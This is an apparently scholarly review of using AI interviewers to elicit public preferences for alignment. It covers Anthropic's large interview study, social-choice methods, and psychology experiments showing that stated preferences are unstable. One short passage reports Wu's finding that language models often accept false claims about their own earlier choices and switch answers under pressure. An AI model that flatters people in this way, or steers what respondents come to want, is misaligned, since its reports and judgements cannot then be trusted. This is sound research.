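Anthropic first tried the tool on 1,250 working people recruited through crowdwork platforms: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Of these, 97% felt that the conversation had captured their thoughts well. In the interviews, 65% said they mainly worked with AI rather than having it do tasks for them, but in a separate analysis of conversations with Claude, people worked with the AI on only 47% of tasks. The two groups were different, and some users may rework Claude's output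 after the chat ends, so the gap doesn't prove that people misreported what they do.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited Claude's users to be interviewed by Claude about AI. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, reports on 80,508 interviews conducted within a week, in 70 languages, with people in 159 countries. Claude asked what they would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI's development could go against what they valued.

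Claude also classified the answers, so its interpretation can shape the results at a second point. It put each person's main wish in one category but could record several worries per person. The most common wish was to do better work (19%), followed by personal growth or wellbeing (14%) and help with managing daily life (14%). The most common worry was unreliable answers (27%), followed by jobs and the economy (22%) and the loss of human autonomy (22%).

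The interviews also revealed things that a list of options would miss. Many people first mentioned productivity, and when Claude asked what that would make possible, they talked about going home earlier or cooking with their mother. People often had both hopes and fears, and those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. That is more useful to a developer than a count of supporters and opponents, because it suggests that the people who want a feature most may also want limits on it.

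### Informing developers or training the model

An interview can affect a model indirectly, when researchers use the findings to decide what to study or build next, or directly, when the answers go into the training data. People at the company can ignore findings they only read. If the answers are used for training, one person's words can alter the model's parameters, and few participants could find out how.

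Anthropic's published uses of the 80,508 interviews are of the first kind. The company wrote that the results inform "how we build Claude", and it says much the same about insights from the interviews in its general description of the tool. It also planned a follow-up study of whether Claude makes people's lives better, and used the interviews for a report on jobs and pay, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026).

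The terms of use allow more than this:

| Document | What Anthropic says it may do |
|---|---|
| Terms for sessions in December 2025 | "conduct research, improve our models and services, and publish our results" |
| Terms for sessions on or after 23 March 2026 | use responses and account information for "research and improvements" |
| Supplemental privacy policy | use responses for "product and model improvement" |

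In the terms for December, Anthropic says it won't use the answers to personalise a participant's later conversations with Claude, but the phrase "improve our models" could cover either design decisions or training. The supplemental policy is clearer. It lists the legal grounds for each use of interview data, with separate entries for research "excluding model training" and "including model training". Both entries give the same grounds: consent where Anthropic has asked for it, scientific research, and legitimate interests.

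Anthropic has therefore reserved the right to train on interviews. None of these documents shows that it has done so, so it would be wrong to say that Claude was trained on what 81,000 people said they wanted. Collective Constitutional AI reports far less about each participant, but it explicitly describes how the public's statements were used in training.

The March 2026 terms also allow more uses of the answers beyond training. Anthropic may share them with selected outsiders, such as researchers or journalists, subject to choices participants make during the session. It may also combine them with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude, and compare one person's answers across several studies.

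### Who answered, and what they gave away

Anthropic writes that the interviews give "a sense of what people want from AI broadly". The respondents had opened Claude accounts at least two weeks earlier and accepted an invitation to talk about AI with an AI. Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it.

The number of interviews doesn't fix this. If Anthropic had drawn 80,508 people at random, a reported percentage would usually fall within about 0.35 points of the true figure. But a larger sample reduces only random error, not the error that comes from interviewing an unrepresentative group.

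The company's own survey of Americans shows how much this can matter. YouGov ran it at around the same time and weighted the answers to match the population, including people who don't use AI. Among those who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job losses, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. In a population split equally between these two groups, the true figure would be 62%, but a study of only the daily users would find 54%, however many of them it interviewed.

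On other questions, the bias would make little difference. Of the people who used AI every day both at work and at home, 74% wanted the government involved in regulating AI, compared with 71% of the public. A developer can't know in advance which questions the bias will distort, so it needs a representative survey to check the interviews against. The headline figures from the survey and the interviews can't be compared directly, because the survey gave people a list of 20 possible harms, while Claude let interviewees name their own.

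Global coverage is also uneven. North America has roughly 5% of the world's people but supplied about 23,000 respondents, or 29% of the total. Sub-Saharan Africa has roughly 15% of the world's people but supplied about 2,000 respondents, or 2%. Anthropic's regional breakdowns help, but its worldwide percentages still give more weight to the places where Claude has the most users. The 500 participants in the moral graph trial matched their population much more closely, although that population was a single country.

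Privacy is harder to protect in an interview than in a survey, because the detail that makes an answer useful can also identify the person who gave it. Anthropic released the transcripts of its 1,250-person trial with participants' consent. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Tianshi Li (2026) then used ordinary language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and that it had made the redactions as a courtesy rather than a safeguard.

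### Statements that represent a whole group

Even with a perfect sample, thousands of transcripts still have to be condensed into something short enough to act on. If a model simply summarises them, readers can't be sure it has given each opinion fair weight. Fish and colleagues address this with social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting. In their approach, generative social choice, a language model can propose any statement, and a voting procedure determines which statements go on the final list, or slate.

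The procedure relies on the model for two tasks. It has to predict how well any statement would capture a given person's view, based on what that person has written or said. It also has to write the statement that would best suit a group. Suppose there are 100 people and room for five statements, so that each statement should represent 20 people:

1. The model looks for the statement that gets the highest possible rating from its 20th most favourable reader.
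2. The program adds this statement to the slate, assigns the 20 most favourable people to it and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the people who remain, until the slate has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a condition they call balanced justified representation. Let $n$ be the number of people, $k$ the number of statements, $u_i(\alpha)$ person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and $\omega(i)$ the statement assigned to that person. The statements must have equal numbers of people, up to rounding, and there must be no group $S$, statement $\alpha$ and rating $\theta$ for which

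$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i)) < \theta \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

In other words, if the procedure could have given 20 people a statement that they all rate at least 5, it must give at least one of them a statement that they rate at least 5.

To see why, suppose that it did, and consider the first round in which the program set aside a member of this group. All 20 members were still available when the round began, so the model could have written the statement they wanted. At least 20 readers must have given a rating of 5 or higher to whatever it wrote instead, or it would not have been the best choice. The program set aside the 20 readers who rated that statement highest, so the group member it set aside rated the statement at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

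This is a modest guarantee. It covers only groups large enough to deserve a statement, and it ensures a good match for at least one member of each group, not necessarily all. It also assumes the model performs both tasks perfectly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) nevertheless describes this as the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation, which a plain chatbot summary lacks.

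Fish and colleagues tested how closely GPT-4o came to the ideal. They surveyed 100 Americans about abortion policy and had the model predict ratings it hadn't seen. Its average error was 0.93 on a seven-point scale. When two people had rated the same statement differently, it correctly predicted who had rated it higher 83% of the time, so its predictions didn't depend only on which statements were popular.

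The procedure then produced five statements, and a new sample of 100 Americans rated them. Fish and colleagues matched these people to the statements in equal groups, and 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one person felt less than "well" represented. This result is impressive on a subject that divides Americans, and it is more convincing because the raters were a new sample.

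*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) relaxes the assumption of a perfect model. Its guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. The paper also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on their total length. Suppose the limit is 100 words, and nine out of ten people share an opinion while the tenth holds the opposite. A slate with ten words for each side would contain something for everyone but make opinion look evenly split. Under the paper's rule, the majority's opinion must fill 90 of the words. On four collections of drug reviews and comments about city improvements, the system beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality.

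Neither study trained a model on its slate, although Boehmer and colleagues mention an earlier pilot in which hundreds of participants said how far chatbots should adapt to their users. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) connects this approach to training by treating a constitution as a kind of election with several winners, in which the candidates are values. It also notes that Collective Constitutional AI offered no formal guarantees about how it chose its principles.

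But a slate that represents people well can be a poor set of instructions. A fair slate on abortion contains statements that contradict each other, and the chatbot still has to send one reply to the girl who asked. Moral graph elicitation deals with this by looking for values that both sides consider wiser than their own, but the model's stories may help create the agreement it finds. Generative social choice keeps the disagreement visible and leaves somebody else to settle it.

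The public may need to see the principles again before training starts, whichever method produces them. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) derives constitutions from people's reasons and values and compares them with constitutions from another method. People had little preference between individual principles from the two methods, but clearly preferred one constitution when they saw each as a whole. Approval of single cards or statements may therefore be a poor guide to whether people would accept the complete set. The paper recommends treating such constitutions as candidates for the people affected to discuss and ratify before a developer uses them.

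## Fifth view: what people tell a model is not what they value

Supporters of the first four views disagree about what to do with a preference record, but they all assume it contains something worth having. A fifth group doubts this. Some in this group think people often have no preference until somebody asks for one. Others think people have preferences but misreport the reasons for them. Still others accept that people know what they want and report it correctly, but argue that wanting something doesn't make it good for them or fair to anyone else. Answering one of these objections may not answer the others.

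### Preferences that form during the questioning

If Maya's preference for coaching articles exists before the interview, she should rank her options the same way whichever of two equivalent questions the model asks. Psychologists call this condition procedure invariance. If her ranking changes with the question, there is no single ranking to record.

Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews decades of experiments in which the order did change. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one of them on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, with bets like these:

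| | Chance to win | Chance to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

Players first chose between a safe bet and a long shot, each worth nine chips on average, and later named the lowest price they would sell each one for. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

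Some players stuck to such answers, and doing so can lose them money even if they never play either bet. Suppose a player prices the long shot at 12 chips and the safe bet at 9, but prefers the safe bet, and will trade on those terms. She buys the long shot for 12, swaps it for the safe bet, and sells that for 9. She has lost three chips and holds neither bet, so she could make the same trades again.

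Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose look mainly at the odds. The form of the question therefore affects how much weight people give each feature. The same thing happened in an experiment on public policy, where 67% of respondents chose the road-safety programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. A model that interviewed the public about road spending could find strong support for that programme or almost none, depending on the form of the question.

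Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, listed thirteen objections to the casino result and designed a study to address them, but the reversals remained. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for inconsistent choices, but a five-minute interview has none of these features.

An obvious objection is that Maya's situation differs from the one in the casino. Slovic applies his claim to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as surgery or a career, and she has been reading about tennis for years. Answers can also be fairly stable. Park and colleagues' participants mostly repeated their answers two weeks later, which would be surprising if they had made them up on the spot.

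But those participants answered the same questions in the same form. A gambler who always chooses the safe bet but always puts a higher price on the long shot would pass that test. A better test would ask the same people about the same thing in two forms. The OPEN study offers less reassuring evidence of this kind, since readers' rankings of features poorly predicted their choices. OPEN's accuracy doesn't show whether people's answers agree across forms, because it learned from comparisons and Handa and colleagues also tested it on comparisons.

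### Reasons that people supply afterwards

Models that interview people often ask them why they like something, which helps only if they know why. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people have little or no direct access to the process behind their judgements, and that when asked for a reason, they name a cause that seems plausible.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers favoured the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers raised it, nearly everyone denied it had mattered. In another study, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon", chosen to make them think of "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the expected answers became twice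 as common. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs and gave reasons such as liking the Tide box.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University then showed, in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), that people will explain choices they never made. The 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked for the reasons behind the choice. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and no more than 26% even including those they reported afterwards. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had been handed, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others praised a smile when the face they had been handed wasn't smiling, so some memory of the real choice had survived.

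The effect, which they call choice blindness, also occurs with things people buy. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, swapped jams and teas after people had tasted or smelled them, and shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, people missed it at least half the time.

The version closest to an interview concerns moral opinions. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements. After they answered, a hidden paper slip reversed the meaning of two statements. The experimenter had participants read their answers aloud, restated each view ("so you do agree that…?") and asked them to explain it. Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one reversed opinion. They corrected strong opinions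 more often than mild ones, but even when they had marked the end of the scale, they left 31% of the reversals uncorrected.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the trick on the kind of data that trains chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies and explained some of their choices. Four times, the screen showed the reply they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They objected to only 9% of these swaps. Wu's conclusion that the labels behind ordinary preference training are unstable goes a little too far, because the participants had made their choices before the swap, and nobody swaps replies in ordinary labelling. The result shows how loosely people hold such choices, but doesn't measure how many labels are wrong.

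Two studies offer good replies. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, measured people's pupils during the trick and report evidence that some notice the swap without mentioning it. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that Argentine participants were less confident about altered answers even when they raised no objection. Their voting intentions also stayed the same, unlike those of Swedish voters in an earlier experiment. The original preference may therefore survive a false report of it. This doesn't help a developer much because, as Wu points out, someone who notices an error and says nothing leaves the same record as someone who never noticed.

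People may also be more willing to correct answers recorded by a computer than answers on a paper form. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of altered political answers when the researchers used a paper trick and 41% in a second experiment that used a computer, so most of the errors went uncorrected in both. The experiments differed in other ways too, but one explanation for the gap is that people are used to software errors and don't expect the answers on a paper form to change.

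Nisbett and Wilson accept that people's reports are sometimes correct, when the real cause is easy to notice and sounds plausible. They also chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. By this account, Maya can probably tell an interviewer that a headline about tennis attracted her. She is less likely to mention an article's length or its place on the page, and length was the strongest predictor of ratings in the PRISM data.

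The best defence against this objection is that some methods use people's choices without needing their reasons. OPEN, for example, only needs to know which article Maya picks. Methods that depend on self-description are more vulnerable to it, since people can misdescribe even a simple rule about email addresses. Value cards require something harder: people must report what they paid attention to when they made a choice, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson think people can't observe.

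### When an accurate preference is a poor guide

Suppose a care worker who has never had a job with paid holidays tells an interviewing model that she wants a scheduling assistant to find her more shifts. She means it, would give the same answer next week, and accepts the extra shifts whenever the assistant offers them. The record of her preferences perfectly predicts her held-out choices. But she may ask for so little time off because she has never been able to rely on getting it.

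Philosophers call this an adaptive preference. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, quotes the economist Amartya Sen's remark that people who have known only misfortune may be "more easily reconciled to deprivations" than others. He gives two more reasons not to treat preferences as authoritative. People want things that harm them, through causes such as ignorance or addiction, and they have preferences, some malicious, about how others should live. Gabriel is writing about preferences revealed through behaviour, but the same points apply to what people say in an interview.

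One remedy is to aim for what the care worker would want if she were rational and had all the facts. An interviewer could tell her what holiday the law entitles her to and then ask again. Gabriel thinks this would remove many errors, but somebody has to decide how to correct what people say, and the data can't settle that. A well-informed person can also still want to hurt someone.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that a preference leaves out most of what a system would need to know. When people say they prefer A to B, they rank the two without giving their reasons, so a model can't tell how they would judge something new. Their ranking also depends on the role in which they answer. For example, most users may say, as readers, that they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and still think that authors should have a veto.

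People can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who must choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without political freedom. She may prefer neither without thinking them equally good. One sign of this is that a small bonus, such as a free flight to one of them, doesn't settle the choice. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent her position. It gives two options with equal scores a probability of 0.5 each, and if the flight adds 0.5 to one score, the probability of choosing that country rises to 0.62. A system that maximised the score would push her towards a country she doesn't prefer.

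Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for preference data in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They think people doing these tasks are usually willing to trade one consideration against another, so a single score can work. That reasoning covers a robot that fills a fridge and probably a ranking of this morning's articles, but not an assistant that shapes what Maya reads for ten years.

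### Norms for a role instead of preferences

For systems with a wider reach, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that a system follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects negotiate those standards. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road, whatever its passenger would prefer. They argue that developers already do something like this when they ask raters which reply is more helpful or less harmful, because the raters are applying a standard rather than saying what they want for themselves.

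They also outline what a good general assistant would do. It would admit uncertainty about what a person wants, help with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer, let someone's values change without manipulating them, and refuse to harm other people. It would still need to learn each user's preferences, but these norms would determine how it used them. In the care worker's case, the scheduling assistant would use the same record, but a norm might require it to tell her about her right to time off and let her decide, rather than simply maximise her shifts.

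Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. They would sometimes give extra weight to the people a mistake would hurt most, because a majority of raters may overlook abuse aimed at a minority.

Interviews could help to find such norms, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name moral graph elicitation as a step in this direction. But the questions and the respondents would have to change. A news service, for example, would ask journalists and people who appear in the news, as well as subscribers, what a recommender should do for its readers. A model is well suited to asking follow-up questions about awkward cases, such as a reader who clicks only on stories about celebrity weddings.

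Separate interviews can't produce an agreement, though, because the respondents never have to answer one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would accept norms that people would hypothetically agree on, which reduces the effort of negotiating. But if a language model predicts that agreement, the people affected haven't agreed to anything and still need to be asked.

Asking about norms does not avoid the first two arguments either. Half of the participants in Hall and colleagues' moral survey judged general principles and the other half judged current issues, and neither half was clearly better at noticing reversals. Norms do have the advantage over private preferences that it matters less if people form their views during the process, provided that the process is fair. A contract, for example, can bind people who had no opinion about its terms before they negotiated.

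### How far the objections reach

Defenders of preference records can say that they promised only to predict people's choices, not to discover their values, and that researchers can test those predictions. If Maya's record predicts what she picks next week, it has captured something useful, even if she first put that preference into words during the interview. This is a fair answer to the first argument and much of the second. It doesn't address the care worker's case, because her record already predicts her choices perfectly.

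They can also argue that an interview may improve a preference. Slovic and two colleagues recommended that people who survey the public about environmental policy work as "architects" who help build a defensible view, rather than as "archaeologists" who dig one up. Slovic also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that a doctor whose explanation helps form a patient's preference should do this consciously and without dominating the patient. A model that interviews people is in a similar position.

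It is hard to tell improvement from influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that measuring how well a system satisfies preferences can't show whether it respects people's agency or shapes what they come to want. A developer would need another check, such as asking whether respondents still stand by an answer after a week and after hearing the case against it.

The remaining reply is that other sources of preference data are no more reliable. A click, like the choice of stockings, is a choice among options that somebody has arranged. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't help much either. Wu had 15 language models choose between replies, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine almost always objected, but some seem to have noticed the error only by checking the reasons they had written earlier. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 1.5% of the time when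 those reasons were in the conversation, and 52% of the time when only its choice was. When Wu told the models that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time.

A fault that every method shares is a poor reason to reject one of them, but the three arguments don't affect all methods equally:

| Argument | Clicks and ratings | Interviews by a model |
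|---|---|---|
| Preferences form during the questioning | Applies, through layout and the form of the question | Applies, and the questions differ from person to person |
| People misreport their reasons | Mostly avoided, since a bare choice needs no reason | Applies to any question that asks why |
| Preferences aren't values | Applies in full | Applies, though the model can ask about circumstances |

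Differences in the questions hide the effect of their wording. With a fixed questionnaire, researchers can give half the respondents a reworded version and measure how much the answers change. When a model writes each question in response to the last answer, researchers have no second version to compare unless they plan for one.

An interviewing model can also summarize a person's answers and ask whether the summary is right. The experimenter in the park did much the same, and most participants endorsed at least one opinion they had just rejected, so a "yes" is weak evidence that the summary is accurate. Developers could instead show respondents their own words beside the summary, or occasionally show them an accurate summary and an altered one and see whether they can pick the accurate one.

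## Does being interviewed by a model change the answers?

If Maya's preferences shift while the model questions her, the record will differ slightly from the preferences she had before the interview. Li and colleagues checked for this in their experiment because earlier research had described machine-learning systems that make people easier to predict by changing how they behave. For each test question, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a prompt. The shares were generally close, so they concluded that the interviews had not influenced people's judgements.

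### How large a shift could this test miss?

On each topic, 26 to 30 people wrote prompts, and 19 to 31 answered each kind of question. Groups this small differ a good deal by chance. The standard error of the gap between two shares is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares who say yes and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes. With 30 people in each group and about half saying yes, the standard error is 13 percentage points, so a gap of 25 points could easily be chance. An interview would have to move the share by roughly 35 points for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling the three kinds of interview gives about 90 people on news and on bread-stealing, but the shift would still have to be about 27 points.

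A shift across many questions would be easier to see than a shift on one. If the interviews had made people much more tolerant of stealing bread, the share saying yes would have risen in most of the 28 scenarios, so the test is decent evidence against a large change in one direction.

The share of people who say yes can stay the same even when many individuals change their minds. Suppose 15 of 30 people would say yes to an article before the interview, and the questioning changes five of them to no and five of the others to yes. The share is still 50%, although a third of the group changed their minds. Li and colleagues couldn't count such changes because nobody judged the test items before the interview.

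The people who wrote prompts had also spent up to five minutes setting out their preferences. If thinking about stolen bread for five minutes changes people's views, it could have changed both groups' views in the same way. The comparison therefore tests whether an interview has a different effect from writing, not whether either has an effect.

### Five versions of one survey

A much larger experiment did find changes. Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,243 American adults to five groups in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, a working paper from Ohio State University, the University of Houston and the survey company CloudResearch. The survey asked, on seven-point scales, whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally if they meet certain requirements, and whether higher tariffs would be good for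 the United States.

| Group | What people did on each issue |
|---|---|
| Rating only | Gave a rating |
| Fixed follow-up | Gave a rating, then answered "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| Interview after | Gave a rating, then talked to an AI interviewer |
| Interview before | Talked to an AI interviewer, then gave a rating |
| Interview only | Talked to an AI interviewer |

At the end of the survey, after questions about personality and politics, everyone rated both issues, in most cases for the second time. The interviewer's prompt allowed three follow-up questions per issue and ruled out leading ones.

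People who talked to the interviewer before giving a rating were 0.35 points more favourable to letting immigrants stay, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.57. This effect is small, about 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly what would result if one person in three moved up a single step and nobody else moved. Austin and colleagues detected no shift on tariffs. With about 400 people in the interviewed group, they would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on immigration, but they could easily have missed an effect half that size.

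The interview may not account for all of the 0.35 points. Only people in this group read a sentence before the rating that began "Now that you have discussed this and thought it through" and asked them to summarise their thoughts. Also, no group wrote down their reasons without an interviewer before giving a first rating, so the experiment can't show whether the interviewer changed people's answers or whether any pause for thought would have done so.

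The groups that gave a rating first allow a better comparison, because one answered a fixed "why?" question and another was interviewed. The table shows how their later ratings differed from the rating-only group's, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Difference from the rating-only group | Fixed "why?" | AI interview |
|---|---|---|
| People who changed their immigration rating | +6 points (2 to 11) | +13 points (9 to 18) |
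| People who changed their tariff rating | +3 points (−1 to 7) | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Shift towards the extremes, immigration | +0.057 (−0.003 to 0.114) | +0.064 (0.007 to 0.123) |
| Shift towards the extremes, tariffs | +0.024 (−0.018 to 0.066) | +0.045 (0.02 to 0.090) |

The last two rows measure how far each rating moved from the middle of the scale. Someone who goes from "agree" to "strongly agree" scores +1, and someone who goes the other way scores −1. An effect of 0.064 therefore means about six extra outward steps for every 100 people, after subtracting the inward ones. Austin and colleagues call this polarisation, but it is a long way from splitting the public into hostile camps. (The lower limit of 0.02 for tariffs may be a misprint for 0.002, since the other intervals are nearly symmetrical.)

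On immigration, the fixed question moved people's ratings away from the middle of the scale almost as much as the interview did, although the interval for its effect just includes zero. Explaining a view therefore seems to account for much of the effect, regardless of who or what asks for the explanation. Ratings did change more often after the interview than after the fixed question, but people also used more than twice as many words in the interview, so they may simply have done more explaining.

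Studies without AI interviewers have also found small effects. Austin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Blumenau in which giving reasons had only limited effects on political attitudes. Another 2025 study, by Hadler, found that open-ended follow-up questions in web surveys made people slightly more likely to go back and change earlier answers.

Open argument by the interviewer can't explain much of any change in people's answers. A language model that checked the transcripts found broken rules in about half of the interviews, but nearly all of these involved asking two questions at once. It flagged the interviewer for correcting people in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back in about 5%, and a closer look suggested that even these figures were too high. However, the prompt told the interviewer to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, and even a neutral question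 about what might change someone's mind can make them think of something that does.

Austin and colleagues also checked whether the interview changed some groups' answers more than others'. It seemed to push Democrats further than others towards supporting immigration and opposing tariffs, which would fit people talking themselves into their party's position. But this pattern came from a set of 588 comparisons, of which only 22 had intervals that excluded zero, fewer than the roughly 29 expected by chance alone.

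### Which reasons end up in the record

The interviews changed the reasons people gave as well as their ratings. When interviewed, people gave an average of 0.75 more reasons on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs than when asked the fixed question. Their reasons also depended on whether the interview came before or after the rating. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had already given a rating, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. About nine of the 41 reasons Austin and colleagues tracked varied with the order. A developer who wants to know why Maya likes coaching articles may therefore get a different answer if she has just chosen one.

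A summary can then distort how common each reason was. Austin and colleagues had a language model read a whole group's interviews, list the main reasons and rate each one's prevalence as high, medium or low. They then had a model label the comments individually and counted the results. The table shows one randomly chosen summary of why people supported letting immigrants stay.

| Reason | Prevalence according to the summary | Share of supporters who gave it |
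|---|---|---|
| No criminal record | Medium | 49% |
| Economic contribution | High | 44% |
| Moral considerations | Medium | 30% |
| Long-term residence | Medium | 14% |
| A simpler legal process | Low | 14% |
| Family and humanitarian concerns | High | 14% |
| Cultural and workforce diversity | Medium | 7% |

The most common reason got a lower label than one that was less than a third as common, and three reasons with almost the same share got three different labels. The summary also listed "security vetting" separately, although no comments were placed in that category, probably because it overlapped with having no criminal record. The individual labels were much more reliable. The researchers checked 300 of them and found four clearly wrong and 16 doubtful. A developer who needs to know how many people want something should count the answers one by one, as Anthropic did with its 80,508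 interviews, rather than ask a model for an overall estimate.

### Saying yes to the chatbot's interpretation

Participants in a study by Hall and colleagues accepted reversed versions of their moral opinions. People may likewise agree when an interviewing model sums up their views wrongly, and *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this with a chatbot.

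The survey organisation NORC at the University of Chicago ran the experiment in July 2024 with 1,800 participants in the United States, and the results appeared in a journal in August 2026. Participants typed answers about the country's most important issue, the economy, their main news source and their occupation. For a third of participants, the chatbot categorised each answer and asked whether the category was right. Three human coders later categorised a sample of 100 answers to each question.

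| Question | Chatbot's categories that respondents confirmed | Chatbot's categories that coders agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| Most important issue | 96% | 80% |
| Whether the economy is doing well | 96% | 91% |
| Reason for that view | 96% | 67% |
| Main news source | 93% | 61% |
| Occupation | 92% | 78% |

When respondents gave reasons for their views of the economy, they accepted 96 of every 100 categories that the chatbot proposed. The coders accepted 67, so respondents accepted at least 29 that the coders rejected. The coders also decided that 10% to 40% of answers fitted none of the categories, while fewer than 5% of respondents chose "none of the above". Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests.

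Some of the gap may arise because respondents knew what they meant, while the coders had only a few typed words to go on. The chatbot never proposed a category that the researchers knew to be wrong, so the experiment can't distinguish people who gave in to its suggestions from people who understood their own answers better than the coders did. But this explanation is less convincing for news sources, where respondents and coders disagreed most, because the name of a newspaper or channel is unlikely to have a meaning that only the respondent knows.

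The errors were often minor. When respondents did reject a category, they tended to pick a similar one, such as inflation instead of jobs. The chatbot also ran on a descendant of GPT-3 and had no example answers. A current model would make fewer mistakes, although people might be no better at catching the rest. Barari and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no question with a list of categories, with the chatbot's choice marked as a suggestion. For Maya, that could mean a list of article types with "coaching" already ticked, which would at least show her the alternatives.

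### Are people more honest with a machine?

A human interviewer can change answers too, since people may hide things that would embarrass them. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a review written largely by staff of an AI company, cites years of research suggesting that people may be more open about sensitive topics in automated surveys than with a human interviewer. It also cites a 2022 study in which people revealed more about themselves to a more conversational chatbot, but gave slightly more answers meant to make a good impression. If that result holds generally, making an automated interviewer more conversational could bring back some of the embarrassment that automation was supposed to remove.

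Studies of interviews by language models mostly suggest that people are more open with a model than with a human interviewer. *MimiTalk* (2025) reports that people were franker with an AI interviewer about academic integrity and unethical uses of AI. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% of 66 respondents said they had felt less pressure than they would with a human researcher. Some respondents in *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) said they were more comfortable talking to the AI, and those given a short survey were more likely to feel at ease with the AI than those given a long one.

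However, people who feel comfortable with an interviewer may still not tell the truth. A stronger test would randomly assign people to a human or an AI interviewer and check their answers against records, such as whether they voted. None of these three studies reports such a test. Some people also feel uncomfortable with AI interviewers. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) reports that people who disclosed little were especially uncomfortable when the AI asked for details about sensitive subjects such as discrimination.

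Greater openness can also come with less depth. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a voice model interviewed 15 students about their use of AI, and a human researcher then asked them what it had been like. Five said they had felt more comfortable or more willing to share because nobody seemed to be watching or judging them. But one said that with no human listening, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers".

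*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) is the only direct, randomised comparison of AI and human interviewers here. It assigned 41 university students to a text chat with one or the other about times when they had needed help with their studies. In about the same time, the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected roughly 65% more text. The study found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few participants it couldn't rule out a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

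Only students in the AI group skipped questions, 22 times in all. They may have felt freer to refuse a machine, which would be an advantage of AI interviews, or they may have tired of the questions. Guven and colleagues used a model with seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result is better evidence about the interview format than about what the best models can do.

### Voice, text and clumsy questions

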